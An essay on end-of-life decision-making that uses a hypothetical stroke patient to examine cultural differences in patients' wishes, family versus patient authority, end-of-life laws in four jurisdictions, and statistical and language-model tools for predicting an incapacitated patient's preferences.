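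The review is weak evidence of what Muslim patients want, because only nine of the studies involved patients, while 25 involved health professionals. Fourteen of the studies came from Saudi Arabia and none from Indonesia, which has more than 200 million Muslims. A nurse who knows only that her patient is Muslim has fairly good grounds to expect him to reject euthanasia, but almost none for guessing what he would want done about a ventilator.

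### What intensive care units do

Hospital records show much larger differences between regions than most surveys of people's wishes do. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) followed patients who died or whose doctors limited their treatment in 199 intensive care units in 36 countries. Doctors withdrew treatment from 52.8% of these patients in Northern Europe, 13.0% in Africa and 5.8% in Latin America. The share who died after a failed attempt at resuscitation was 3.7% in Northern Europe and 65.4% in Africa, although only 162 of the study's 12,850 patients were in Africa.

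These figures record what doctors did, and patients seldom seem to have had much influence on it, so the figures don't show that Northern Europeans are more willing than Africans to let go of life. *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income* (Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues, 2025) is a further analysis of 10,547 deaths from the same study. Doctors gave the patient's request as a reason for limiting treatment in 8.9% of deaths, the family's request in 16.8%, and the failure of maximal treatment in 46.4%.

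When Martin-Loeches and colleagues sorted the deaths by national income, they found a steep gradient.

| How the patient died | High-income countries | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| After doctors withheld treatment | 37.3% | 42.6% | 15.9% |
| After doctors withdrew treatment | 42.6% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| After failed resuscitation | 13.1% | 35.1% | 70.7% |

The last column covers just 157 people, and no low-income country took part. Even so, attitudes to death seem unlikely to line up this neatly with national income by chance.

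Countries within a region also differ widely. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes an earlier European study in which the share of patients whose treatment doctors withdrew ranged from 5% to 69% across countries. That study covered 37 units in 17 countries, or about two per country, so some of the national differences may be differences between hospitals.

Asia varies at least as much. *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Asia* (Phua, Joynt and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2012 survey of 1,465 doctors in 16 countries and regions. For patients with no real chance of recovering a meaningful life, 70.2% said they often or almost always withheld treatment, but only 20.7% said they often or almost always withdrew it. About three quarters considered the two ethically different, whereas many Western guidelines treat them as equivalent.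 This looks like a real regional pattern, and it matters in Mrs Lin's case because her ventilator is already running.

The pattern no longer holds when doctors consider a particular patient. Phua's team described someone with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest and asked doctors whether they would keep the ventilator going and start antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs if needed. Overall, 53.8% said they would, but the figure was 6.1% in one country and 87.2% in another, so someone who knows only that a hospital is in Asia can predict very little about what its doctors would do.

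### How much a group reveals

Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that 60% of people in the first and 40% in the second would want treatment to continue. This is a substantial difference that a large enough survey would easily detect. A doctor who knows only which group each patient belongs to does best by guessing "continue" for everyone in the first group and "stop" for everyone in the second. She will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if she didn't know the groups, a gain of one correct guess in ten.

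Statisticians can also express this as a share of the variation. For a yes-or-no wish that half of all people hold, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average differs from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variation, and the other 96% is between people in the same group.

Knowing a patient's cultural group often doesn't help a doctor guess what the patient wants. If 30% of one group and 15% of another want treatment to continue, people in the first group are twice as likely to want it. But most people in both groups don't, so the best guess for any patient in either group is still "stop". A doctor who knows the patient's group will make the same guesses, and the same mistakes, as one who doesn't.

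Real differences can be larger than 60% versus 40%. In the American survey, the odds that Black participants considered it important to use all available treatments were 3.3 times the odds for White participants. If 40% of White participants had agreed, about 69% of Black participants would have. A doctor who guessed participants' views from their race would still misjudge 31% of Black participants and 40% of White participants.

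Group figures are far more useful to someone planning for thousands of people. A hospital that knows 60% of its patients share a language or a faith can hire interpreters and chaplains accordingly, without needing to know which patients will use them. A statistical model can also combine group figures with other evidence about a patient, though the same arithmetic applies there.

### Law, money and palliative care

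Even where groups do differ, the cause may be law rather than values. Ethicus-2 found that national end-of-life legislation was among the factors linked to limits on treatment. In Phua's survey, doctors who saw a greater legal risk had nearly twice the odds of refusing to write a do-not-resuscitate order for the patient with brain damage. A family whose doctor sees such a risk might want the order as much as a family in Oslo would, but be refused it.

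Money may matter at least as much as culture. Wozniak, Tabah and colleagues (2024), in *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients*, studied 519 intensive care patients who died after catching a bloodstream infection in hospital. They tested country, hospital and patient factors one at a time, allowing for differences between hospitals. Only the patient's age and the share of national income spent on health were linked to a decision to forgo treatment. Each extra percentage point of health spending was associated with 79% higher odds of forgoing treatment. The study did not test culture or religion, and health spending could be a proxy for either.

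Cost can also push the other way, toward stopping treatment. In a second paper on the same survey, Phua, Joynt and colleagues (2016) compared doctors' responses in poorer and richer parts of Asia. One case involved a patient with a reasonable chance of survival whose family asked to stop treatment for financial reasons. Doctors in poorer countries had about five times the odds of agreeing, although they were generally less willing than doctors in richer countries to limit treatment. Someone who later read that patient's record might mistake the family's decision for acceptance of death, when they had run out of money.

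The supply of palliative care affects what people ask for as well as what they get. Lin, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *The congruence between the preferred and actual places of death*, followed cancer patients in Wuhan, China. Of the 410 who died during the study, 83.7% at first wanted to die at home. In the last month of life, this share had fallen to 68.1%, and the share who preferred a hospital had risen from 9.3% to 24.4%. Only 36.6% of those who still wanted to die at home did so, and none of the 25 patients who wanted to die in a hospice facility did.

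Some of these patients may have changed their minds as they got sicker. But 69% had pain in their last month, and 89% never received hospice care, which was scarce in Wuhan and only partly covered by insurance. A patient who chooses hospital because nobody can control her pain at home might choose differently if she had a nurse and morphine there, so it would be a mistake to record her choice as a Chinese preference for dying in hospital.

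### A value or an injustice

Do-not-resuscitate orders in the United States are the hardest case. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of people with severe brain injuries. In one, 18% of White patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 12% of Black and 13% of Hispanic patients. Most of the studies that looked at race also found that doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from White patients more often.

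These figures may partly reflect patients' values. Some Black patients want every available treatment because they think life is worth prolonging, or because they believe God, not a doctor, should decide when it ends. Treating that wish as merely a product of oppression would deny that these patients have opinions of their own.

They may also reflect mistrust. Steinhauser and colleagues, who found the threefold difference in odds, said it could come from either a preference for treatment or distrust of a mostly White medical profession. Hira, Palnati and Bhakta (2025), in *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, also name systemic racism and distrust among the influences on how African Americans approach end-of-life care. A patient who thinks hospitals give up on Black people too soon has a sensible reason to refuse an order that allows staff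 to do less.

Some patients may have no do-not-resuscitate order because nobody asked them about one. These orders usually follow a conversation, and a table of orders doesn't distinguish patients who refused one from patients whose doctors never raised the subject. *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that American cancer patients from minorities have fewer and poorer conversations about their goals than White patients do. The paper suggests that some clinicians assume these patients don't want to have them.

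Among the patients and relatives in the 1999 survey, those with a degree or a high income were much less likely to want all available treatments. The researchers could not separate income and education from the racial difference in their full sample, so some of that difference may reflect class.

The White rate isn't necessarily the right one either. One in five of the Ethicus-2 patients whose doctors limited treatment left hospital alive, so these decisions also affect people who might survive. A hospital that raised the rate of orders for Black patients to the White rate might be correcting a failure to ask, or it might be spreading a habit of giving up on treatment early. It could find out more by recording who was offered an order, what they answered and why.

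Suppose a Black woman with capacity refuses an order because she expects the staff to neglect her once she has signed it. Her doctor should respect the refusal. The decision is hers whatever her reason, and overruling it would confirm her fear. The doctor can also address the fear, for example by writing down which treatments will continue or arranging a second opinion from someone she trusts. If she then accepts the order, her refusal was mostly about trust. If she still refuses, the doctor has learned something about her values.

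This is much harder after she has lost capacity. Her surrogate could ask what she would choose given her fear of the hospital, or what she would choose if she had reason to trust it. Substituted judgment seems to favour the first question, because it concerns her as she was, with the beliefs she held. But a surrogate who knows her suspicions were wrong about this particular hospital might reasonably answer the second instead, since she would presumably have wanted to know she was mistaken. The risk is that almost any surrogate or doctor who disagrees with her can persuade himself that she was misinformed.

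A hospital that wrote "Black patients prefer more treatment" into its training would present the effects of mistrust as a fact about culture. That would give the hospital less reason to become trustworthy and its doctors another reason not to ask patients what they want.

### Mrs Lin's background

So far the only clue to Mrs Lin's background is her name. Suppose she grew up in Wuhan and moved to the United States at 40, and her doctor wants to know whether this helps.

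It gives the doctor some good questions. Many patients in the Wuhan study wanted to die at home, so he could ask Mrs Lin's children whether she ever talked about that, and whether anyone has explained hospice care to them. A social worker told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that many of her Chinese immigrant patients want to know how long they have, because the funeral matters so much to them and they have relatives to speak to first. Mrs Lin can no longer be told, but her children may know what she wanted for her funeral and whom she would want at her bedside.

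We can infer very little from Mrs Lin's background about whether she would want the ventilator. The one international study of ethnicity in Abboud and colleagues' review found that doctors withdrew treatment less often from brain-injured patients of Chinese ethnicity, but this is again evidence of what doctors did, not of what patients wanted. Participants in the Wuhan study had terminal cancer and were asked where they wished to die, not whether they would want to be kept breathing after a stroke. Mrs Lin has also spent 38 years in another country, where her friends, her doctors and perhaps her religion may have changed her views. Hira and colleagues describe a small Canadian study of Chinese immigrants in palliative care, which urged nurses to look beyond such ethnic generalisations.

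Even a strong generalisation would not count for much against what she said. Suppose, generously, that 60% of women with her background would want treatment to continue, which is odds of 3 to 2, and that a woman who would refuse the ventilator is three times as likely as one who would accept it to tell her daughter that she doesn't want machines. After that remark the odds become 3 to 6, and the chance that she would want to continue falls from 60% to 33%. Both numbers are invented, and the daughter may have misremembered or misunderstood. But even a moderately informative remark can outweigh the group figure, and her son and daughter disagree despite knowing her background far better than the doctor does. He would therefore do better to spend his time on what Mrs Lin meant by "machines" than on what Chinese people think about death.

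## Who is told the truth and who has the final word

Some patients care more about who decides than about the decision. A man with failing kidneys may have no opinion on dialysis but feel very strongly that his wife, not his brother, should talk to the doctors. A survey about what makes a good death would miss this preference.

A patient who doesn't know she is dying can't decide much about how she dies, so relatives who mean to decide for her often ask the doctor to keep the diagnosis from her. But wanting to know is different from wanting to decide, and some patients want to be told everything but leave the decisions to others.

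### Four groups in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence on both wishes is three decades old. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers from the respondent's own ethnic group described a person with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked whether the doctor should tell the patient and who should mainly decide whether to put the patient on life-prolonging machines.

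| | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient the diagnosis | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| Tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| Let the patient decide about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

Among Korean Americans, 57% thought the family should decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. At least 90% of every group thought the family should hear the diagnosis and prognosis, so people disagreed about disclosure only on whether the patient should hear them too. European Americans were less individualistic than their reputation suggests, since nearly a third did not think a doctor should tell a dying patient the prognosis.

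Ethnicity predicted these answers better than age, religion, income or education did, but it still predicted individual answers poorly. A doctor who guessed "the patient should decide" for all 800 people would have been right about 48.5% of them. Guessing "the family" for the Mexican and Korean Americans instead would have raised this to 57%. Answers also differed by age within groups. Among Korean Americans, 52% of those under 81 wanted the patient to know the diagnosis, compared with 25% of those who were older. More recently, the people Hammami and colleagues questioned in Riyadh differed widely on how much weight their families should give to their wishes.

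Mexican Americans who spoke more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were much more likely than other Mexican Americans to want the patient to know the diagnosis (83% against 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support (36% against 42%, a difference that could easily be chance). Blackhall and colleagues conclude that people adopt the American model of patient autonomy as they acculturate. Their figures support this for telling patients the diagnosis but not for letting them decide about life support, though the acculturated group had only about 40 people.

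The wording of the questions also limits what a doctor can conclude from the answers. Respondents gave their opinion about "a person" with cancer, and a respondent may think most people can't bear such news but still want it herself. The question about life support did not specify whether the patient could still speak, so some who answered "the family" may have pictured someone unconscious.

All the respondents were born before about 1930, a generation before Mrs Lin, and attitudes can change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer, and a 1979 survey in which 97% had a policy of telling them. A family that asks an American doctor to withhold a diagnosis today is asking for what was normal in American hospitals within Mrs Lin's lifetime.

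### When the words themselves do harm

Relatives who don't want a patient told the truth usually fear that the patient will lose hope. Many Navajo people object for a different reason. Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, including eight healthcare providers, for a 1995 study summarised in the Catholic Health Association's *Trends and Ideas*. Their informants believed that people should think and talk "in the Beauty Way", meaning positively, because speaking of a bad outcome can bring it about. One woman's father refused an operation after the surgeon gave the routine warning that he might not wake up.

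Only three of the 22 informants whom Carrese and Rhodes asked about advance directives found them acceptable. This was a small interview study rather than a survey, so the proportion could be quite different among Navajo people in general. But it exposed a real conflict for clinical staff. The Indian Health Service told them to respect tribal beliefs when discussing death, while a federal law, the Patient Self-Determination Act, required them to raise advance directives with patients. A nurse could hardly do both with a patient who believed the conversation was dangerous.

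A doctor can take the belief seriously without sharing it. The father who refused surgery lost any benefit the operation could have given him.

Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and make their own decisions, or would rather leave both to their family. This is good advice, but if doctors ask only after a bad scan, any attentive patient will realize the news is bad. Doctors can avoid this by asking every patient at the first appointment, before there are any results. They can also talk about other people ("some people in your position want to know, and others prefer that we speak to their children"), which lets a Navajo patient reply without discussing his own death.

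Software could easily mishandle disclosure. Rahman and colleagues tested a voice system for emergency departments that ends by asking patients what would matter most if time became short. A patient whose family has kept her prognosis from her may learn it from that question.

### The case for letting the family decide

The philosopher Ruiping Fan thinks that families who take over these decisions are often entitled to. Most bioethicists had assumed that the principle of autonomy has the same core everywhere and that different countries merely apply it differently. In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), Fan argued that the Western and East Asian principles have no shared core at all, because one gives the decision to the individual and the other gives it to the family. His case for the East Asian principle goes roughly like this:

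1. What is good for a patient does not depend only on what she happens to want. It is an objective matter, and her family can judge it together.
2. People depend on their families, and living in harmony with them is part of a good life.
3. The patient and her family therefore face a serious illness as a single unit, and the decisions about it belong to that unit.
4. So the family, including the patient, has the final authority, and a doctor who takes instructions from the patient alone is listening to only part of the family.

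If the first premise is right, the studies of relatives' accuracy matter much less. Fan could reply that the Japanese relatives who overestimated the patients' wish to live longer may still have been right about what was good for them. But he would then need another reason to trust the family's judgment, and family members often disagree. Mrs Lin's son and daughter, for example, have reached opposite conclusions about what is good for her.

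I doubt the third premise follows from the second. Mrs Lin's illness will change her children's lives, which gives them a strong claim to be heard. But a woman's choice of husband also affects her whole family, and most people who value family harmony would still not let her parents choose him.

Kwan shares Fan's starting point but argues, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, that Fan has misread the tradition. On Kwan's reading, Confucian harmony needs people with different moral personalities who cooperate peacefully but need not agree. A family in which everyone must reach the same decision would be less harmonious in this sense.

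In his reply, Fan rejects the idea that parents may dominate their children or that individuals may decide alone. He thinks the individual and the family both have moral authority over important matters, and that each can veto a decision. He admits this does not come directly from the classical texts, but believes it fits broader Confucian teaching about the family.

Two vetoes can easily produce a deadlock. Suppose Mrs Lin were awake and wanted the ventilator off, while her family wanted it on. With each side able to veto the other's choice, the ventilator would keep running because it was already on. If they had disagreed in the same way before the doctors connected her, she might never have gone on it. In practice, whoever prefers the current situation wins, and neither Fan nor his critics would defend that as a principle.

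### The case for letting the patient hand the decision over

A family may end up making the decision for a quite different reason, which is that the patient wanted it to:

1. An adult with capacity may accept or refuse treatment for her own reasons, without having to justify them.
2. Choosing who will decide is one of the choices she may make.
3. She chose a relative, freely and with a fair idea of what she was handing over.
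4. So the relative decides with her authority, even if she would have chosen differently herself.

This argument from delegation fits well with relational autonomy, the view that people form and exercise their choices through relationships, including by letting others decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places relational autonomy within feminist philosophy, alongside criticisms of older accounts of autonomy. Drawing on their survey, Blackhall and colleagues similarly argue that letting patients choose family-centred decision-making broadens respect for autonomy, and that forcing patients to decide for themselves may be a new form of paternalism.

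The second premise is open to challenge, because some choices seem too personal to hand over. A woman can't have her son vote or marry on her behalf, for example. But nobody has to vote in her place if she doesn't vote, whereas someone has to decide about her ventilator if she is unconscious. If she can't choose her son to decide, the law or the hospital will choose someone for her, which is hardly more respectful.

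Fan would probably object that delegation misdescribes the families he has in mind. A grandmother who leaves medical matters to her sons does not think of herself as lending them a right, and she might find the suggestion cold. Fan may well be right. But whether or not she accepts the theory, her doctor needs to know that she is content with the arrangement and that someone would listen if she stopped being content.

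A family that follows Fan and a family to whom the patient has delegated authority usually look the same to nurses. But a patient who has delegated authority can change her mind, or choose a friend instead of a relative. This difference matters in families where something has gone wrong.

### A patient whom nobody asked

Take an 82-year-old Korean American woman with newly diagnosed cancer, whose sons ask the doctor to speak only to them. She has decision-making capacity, but nobody has asked her what she wants.

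Delegation can't justify the sons' request, because the patient has not delegated anything. The survey suggests she might well approve, since 57% of the Korean Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. But 28% wanted the patient to decide, and the doctor can find out in five minutes which she prefers.

Fan's later view supports the sons less than one might expect, because it lets the patient veto the family's decision. She can't veto a plan she has never heard of, so if Fan means the veto seriously, someone has to tell her at least that there is a decision to make.

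If she has already lost capacity, her sons can only try to work out whom she would have wanted to decide for her. This is again substituted judgment, now about who decides instead of which treatment she would want, and the relatives in Riyadh were not good at it.

### A patient pressed into silence

Suppose the doctor does ask, and the woman glances at her eldest son and replies, "They will decide." A patient who was happy to leave everything to her sons might say the same, so the doctor may not be able to tell from her answer whether this is what she wants.

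If she is afraid of her sons, the third premise of the delegation argument is false, because she did not choose freely. Fan would also condemn the sons, since he rejects domination within the family. But his view makes the problem harder to discover, because the doctor would have to treat her as separate from her family to find out.

Relational autonomy is more helpful here because it considers her relationship with her sons as well as what she says. One question is whether she could have refused them without suffering for it. The doctor can see her alone, with a professional interpreter instead of a relative, and ask again on another day. A private conversation can reveal pressure but can't rule it out, because she may still give the answer that makes life easiest at home.

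Legal safeguards protect people better against pressure to sign something than against pressure to say nothing. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Advance Decision on Life-sustaining Treatment Ordinance* (2024) invalidates a directive procured by "wrongful means", which include deception, harassment and undue influence. That rule doesn't help a woman who never makes a directive because her sons forbid it.

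### A daughter with no standing

In some families the sons make the decisions and a daughter does the nursing. She may bathe her mother and sleep in the next room without her brothers consulting her about anything.

Fan's argument depends heavily on whom the family includes. If the daughter has to give way for the sake of harmony, the family's judgment will leave out the view of the person who knows most about the mother's daily life. Under Kwan's account of harmony, the daughter would have a say without everyone having to agree with her.

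Under the delegation argument, the mother is allowed to leave her daughter out. Caring for a patient doesn't give a relative the right to decide for her, and the mother may be fully aware of how much her daughter does and still prefer her son's judgment. This would be unfair to the daughter, but a patient is allowed to be unfair when she chooses her own surrogate.

However, even if the son is chosen to decide and the daughter has no authority, what the mother told her daughter can still be important evidence of her wishes. If the son refuses to listen to his sister, he decides without that evidence.

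### How strictly patients want their own words followed

A patient can also state a wish and allow someone else to override it. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests.

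| Leeway to override | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

For two in five patients, "stop my dialysis" was an order, and for nearly a third it was little more than a suggestion. Both kinds of patient could sign identical directives, so a surrogate who departed from the directive would be disobeying the first kind but doing something the second kind allowed.

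The question made leeway sound attractive, because patients had to assume that overriding their wishes would be in their best interests. Strikingly, 39% still refused to allow any. But these patients had one disease and were imagining another, more than thirty years ago, so nobody should apply the percentages to Mrs Lin.

In a later American study, *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91% of patients wanted to include their family in future discussions about end-of-life care, while only 36% wanted to include their doctors. Patients were also most comfortable with laws that would let their family decide if they lost capacity. The wish to have one's family decide is therefore not limited to immigrants or to East Asia.

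### Four laws

South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Israel have all passed laws on end-of-life decisions that give priority to what the patient decided in advance. The laws differ mostly over what happens when the patient has left nothing in writing, which is the usual situation.

**South Korea** passed its law in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Two court cases had shaped the debate. In one, the courts punished a doctor who took a patient off life support at the family's request. In the other, the Supreme Court allowed doctors in Seoul to stop treating a woman in a vegetative state, which they did in 2009. *South Korea's End-of-Life Care Decisions Act* explains that legislators tried to limit the law to the "dying stage", where they expected less controversy.

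The National Agency for Management of Life-sustaining Treatment sets out the steps. Two doctors must first agree that the patient is close to death, with no possibility of recovery. They then look for a document in which the patient refused treatment. If there isn't one and the patient can't communicate, at least two relatives can give matching accounts of what the patient wanted. If they can't, the whole family can decide, but only unanimously.

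The rule was hard to use because "the whole family" originally included so many people. Jung (2018), in *Rule on ending life-sustaining treatment to be more practical*, reported an amendment that narrowed the group from March 2019. A single son or daughter can still block a family decision to stop treatment.

Lee reports in *One year into well-dying law... 36,000 patients quit palliative care* that relatives made about seven in ten of the decisions in the law's first year. This figure probably includes both relatives who reported the patient's wishes and relatives who made the choice themselves. More than 110,000 people also signed directives that year, and Lee describes them as wanting to spare their families a difficult decision.

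By October 2025, doctors had withheld or stopped treatment under the law in more than 450,000 cases (The Asia Business Daily, *Cumulative Discontinuation of Life-Sustaining Treatment Surpasses 450,000 Cases*). The law still covered only the dying phase in June 2026, when Herald Business (2026) reported that the government would begin discussing whether to extend it to terminal illness. The government also planned to let people register directives online.

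**Taiwan** has two relevant laws. One, the Patient Right to Autonomy Act, in force since 2019, requires doctors to inform the patient and allows them to inform her relatives too unless she objects. Anyone who wants to make a directive must first attend a consultation, normally with at least one close relative, but relatives can't obstruct her decision afterwards. *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* presents the family as supporting the patient's autonomy, but a family that disapproves of her directive would presumably use the consultation to try to talk her out of it.

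In Taiwan, terminally ill patients who have left nothing in writing come under the older Hospice Palliative Care Act. If several relatives have the same rank, such as two adult children, the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Enforcement Rules of the Hospice Palliative Care Act* allow any one of them to consent to stopping treatment, as long as the consent doesn't contradict what the patient said while conscious. In South Korea, by contrast, one child can block a decision to stop treatment.

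**Hong Kong**'s ordinance, the newest of the four, took effect on 31 July 2026, except for its provisions on electronic directives and one amendment, under the Hong Kong government's *Advance Decision on Life-sustaining Treatment Ordinance (Commencement) Notice 2026* (2026). A patient making a directive needs two witnesses who won't benefit from her death. One must be a doctor, who has to explain what the directive will do before she signs. Relatives who want to hide her illness from her will find that hard to reconcile with letting her make a directive about it.

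The Hong Kong Academy of Medicine's *Best Practice Guidelines on Advance Medical Directives* (2025) acknowledge that family decision-making is common in Hong Kong and encourage doctors to seek the family's agreement. But relatives can't overrule a valid directive. Without a directive, doctors decide according to the patient's best interests, which include her earlier preferences and her religious and cultural beliefs. A relative normally co-signs a lasting order not to resuscitate, but the signature only records agreement with the doctors' assessment.

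In one of the academy's examples, a 79-year-old woman with dementia who loves eating signs a directive refusing a feeding tube. Her daughter supports her and feeds her by hand. After several hospital admissions for suspected aspiration (food or fluid getting into the lungs), the daughter wonders whether to revoke the directive, which the guidelines clearly don't allow her to do.

This protects a mother who meant her refusal strictly. But if she was like the 31% of dialysis patients who wanted to give complete leeway, the law holds her to her words more firmly than she intended. The ordinance does allow doctors to set an instruction aside if something happens that the patient did not foresee and that would probably have changed her decision. The doctors make that judgment, though the daughter can tell them what her mother was like.

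**Israel**'s Dying Patient Act, as passed in 2005, covers patients whom doctors expect to die within six months even with treatment. It presumes that a patient wants to live unless evidence shows otherwise. A patient can provide that evidence in a directive or appoint someone to decide, and people close to her can testify to her wishes. The Act distinguishes continuous treatment, such as a ventilator, from treatment given in sessions, such as dialysis. Doctors may decline to start a ventilator or to begin the next dialysis session, but they may not switch off a ventilator that is keeping a patient alive. The committee behind the law proposed putting ventilators on timers, so that each period would count as a new treatment.

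Suppose that Mrs Lin met the medical conditions in each of the four laws, and that her children still disagreed.

| | Could she have appointed her son? | What happens to the ventilator? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No | It stays on, because her children neither agree about her wishes nor decide unanimously |
| Taiwan | Yes, in writing | It could stop with her daughter's consent alone |
| Hong Kong | No | Her doctors decide what is in her best interests |
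| Israel | Yes, in writing | It stays on, even if her children come to agree |

In practice, a Taiwanese doctor would probably hesitate to remove a ventilator with one child's signature while the other objected. But the legal outcome for the same family, with the same two remarks, differs from place to place. An AI system that advised the Lins without knowing which law applied could tell the daughter she had a power she lacked, or fail to mention one she had.

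### "My son will decide"

None of the four laws would treat Mrs Lin's remark to her doctor as a formal appointment. The remark may still have moral weight, and the argument from delegation best explains why. She had capacity and named one person, but it remains uncertain whether she spoke freely and how much she meant to delegate.

The doctor who heard her can help with both. He may remember whether her son was in the room, and whether she was answering a question or trying to end the conversation. Her earlier life is relevant too. If she gave her son control of her money when she retired and never seemed to regret it, she may well have meant him to use his own judgment. If she ran her own affairs until the stroke and argued with him about most things, she more likely expected him to pass on her wishes.

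Her remark about machines then looks less like a competing instruction. She could have wanted to avoid machines and also wanted her son to have the last word, just as many of Sehgal's patients stated a wish and allowed someone to override it. On this reading, the son decides, but he has to take the daughter's evidence into account.

He should therefore be able to explain why his mother's words do not settle the matter. He might think she meant years on a ventilator, and would have accepted three weeks to see whether she woke up. That is a judgment about her, and the doctors can test it against the prognosis. If he says only that he can't bear to lose her, he is no longer deciding on her behalf, although she might have forgiven even that if she had given him complete leeway.

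A model that predicted Mrs Lin's wishes would help her son, but only partly. If it correctly predicted that she would refuse the ventilator, he would know what she wanted, but not whether she had wanted him to be bound by it.

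## Predicting one patient's wishes with a model

Researchers have proposed two kinds of model for patients like Mrs Lin. One would infer her wishes from surveys of similar people, and the other from her own words and choices. Early tests of both have used only invented patients or people who could still answer for themselves.

### Asking people like her

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor (PPP) in 2014. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey a large number of people about which treatments they would accept in various imagined illnesses, and record each person's age, sex, ethnicity, education, religion, health, general values and relevant experiences. They would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which answers. When a patient lost capacity, her doctors would enter her characteristics and get a probability,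 such as a 70% chance that she would refuse dialysis.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the model's prediction. Doctors could discuss it with the surrogate, follow it unless the surrogate objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. Under the third, Mrs Lin's son could not override a prediction based on survey data simply by objecting to it.

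Eleven years passed before anyone published a working version. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing, all of them over 50, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* They tried to predict one thing, which was whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained three models:

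- a simple one that used only demographic data
- a clinical one that used information a hospital would probably have on file
- a personalised one that added more about the person's individual preferences

The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been used for testing. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three did better than the participants' own partners.

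A model given little more than a person's age and sex predicted their wishes more accurately than the partner they lived with. But the models had information the partners lacked. Each model had learned from more than 1,400 other people's answers how common each answer was. A husband who knew that most people his wife's age gave a particular answer might have guessed better too.

As with relatives' scores, 70.6% means little unless we know how the answers were divided. If 70% of the participants gave the same answer, the model did hardly better than giving that answer for everyone would have. Even the best model was only slightly more accurate than relatives, who scored 68% in older studies, although those studies asked different questions.

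### Building a copy of one person

The personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would learn mainly from the patient's own data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed it partly to answer critics who thought predictions from other people's data failed to respect the patient's autonomy. Ferrario and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, call the series of increasingly personalised designs a "race for Px".

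To build a P4, developers take an ordinary large language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, here the patient's. That collection could include her emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires, recorded interviews and choices in imagined medical scenarios. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the kind of thing she would say. Developers can give a source more influence by training the model on it several times. After she loses capacity, her family or doctors describe the situation to the model and ask what she would want.

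After a critic asked whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values, Earp and colleagues chose the second. If a woman would refuse an intravenous drug only because needles terrify her, they don't think the P4 should recommend withholding the drug. This is a reasonable view of substituted judgment, but it makes the P4 harder to test, because the usual experiments compare predictions with the choices people say they would make. In such an experiment, predicting the woman's refusal would count as correct, even though the P4's designers would consider it a mistake.

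### What the early tests found

Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, made one of the first attempts to make a language model consider a patient's values. They gave existing models simulated clinical notes and profiles of what the patient valued, and the models produced medically reasonable recommendations. This is a useful first step, since a clinical advisor must at least use the profile and suggest sensible treatment. But a patient can still refuse a reasonable recommendation, and simulated patients have no actual wishes to compare the recommendations with.

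Evidence is mixed on whether language models can learn one person's values at all. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used data from 132 people, each of whom had made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependants and how much they drank. For each person, the researchers put 20 of the choices into a language model's prompt and asked it to make the other 20 as that person would. They also fitted two much simpler models to the same 20 examples.

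| | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Four of the eight language models tested did slightly or clearly worse with the examples than without them. The simple models' results show that 20 choices contained plenty of information about the person who made them, so the language models didn't fail for lack of evidence.

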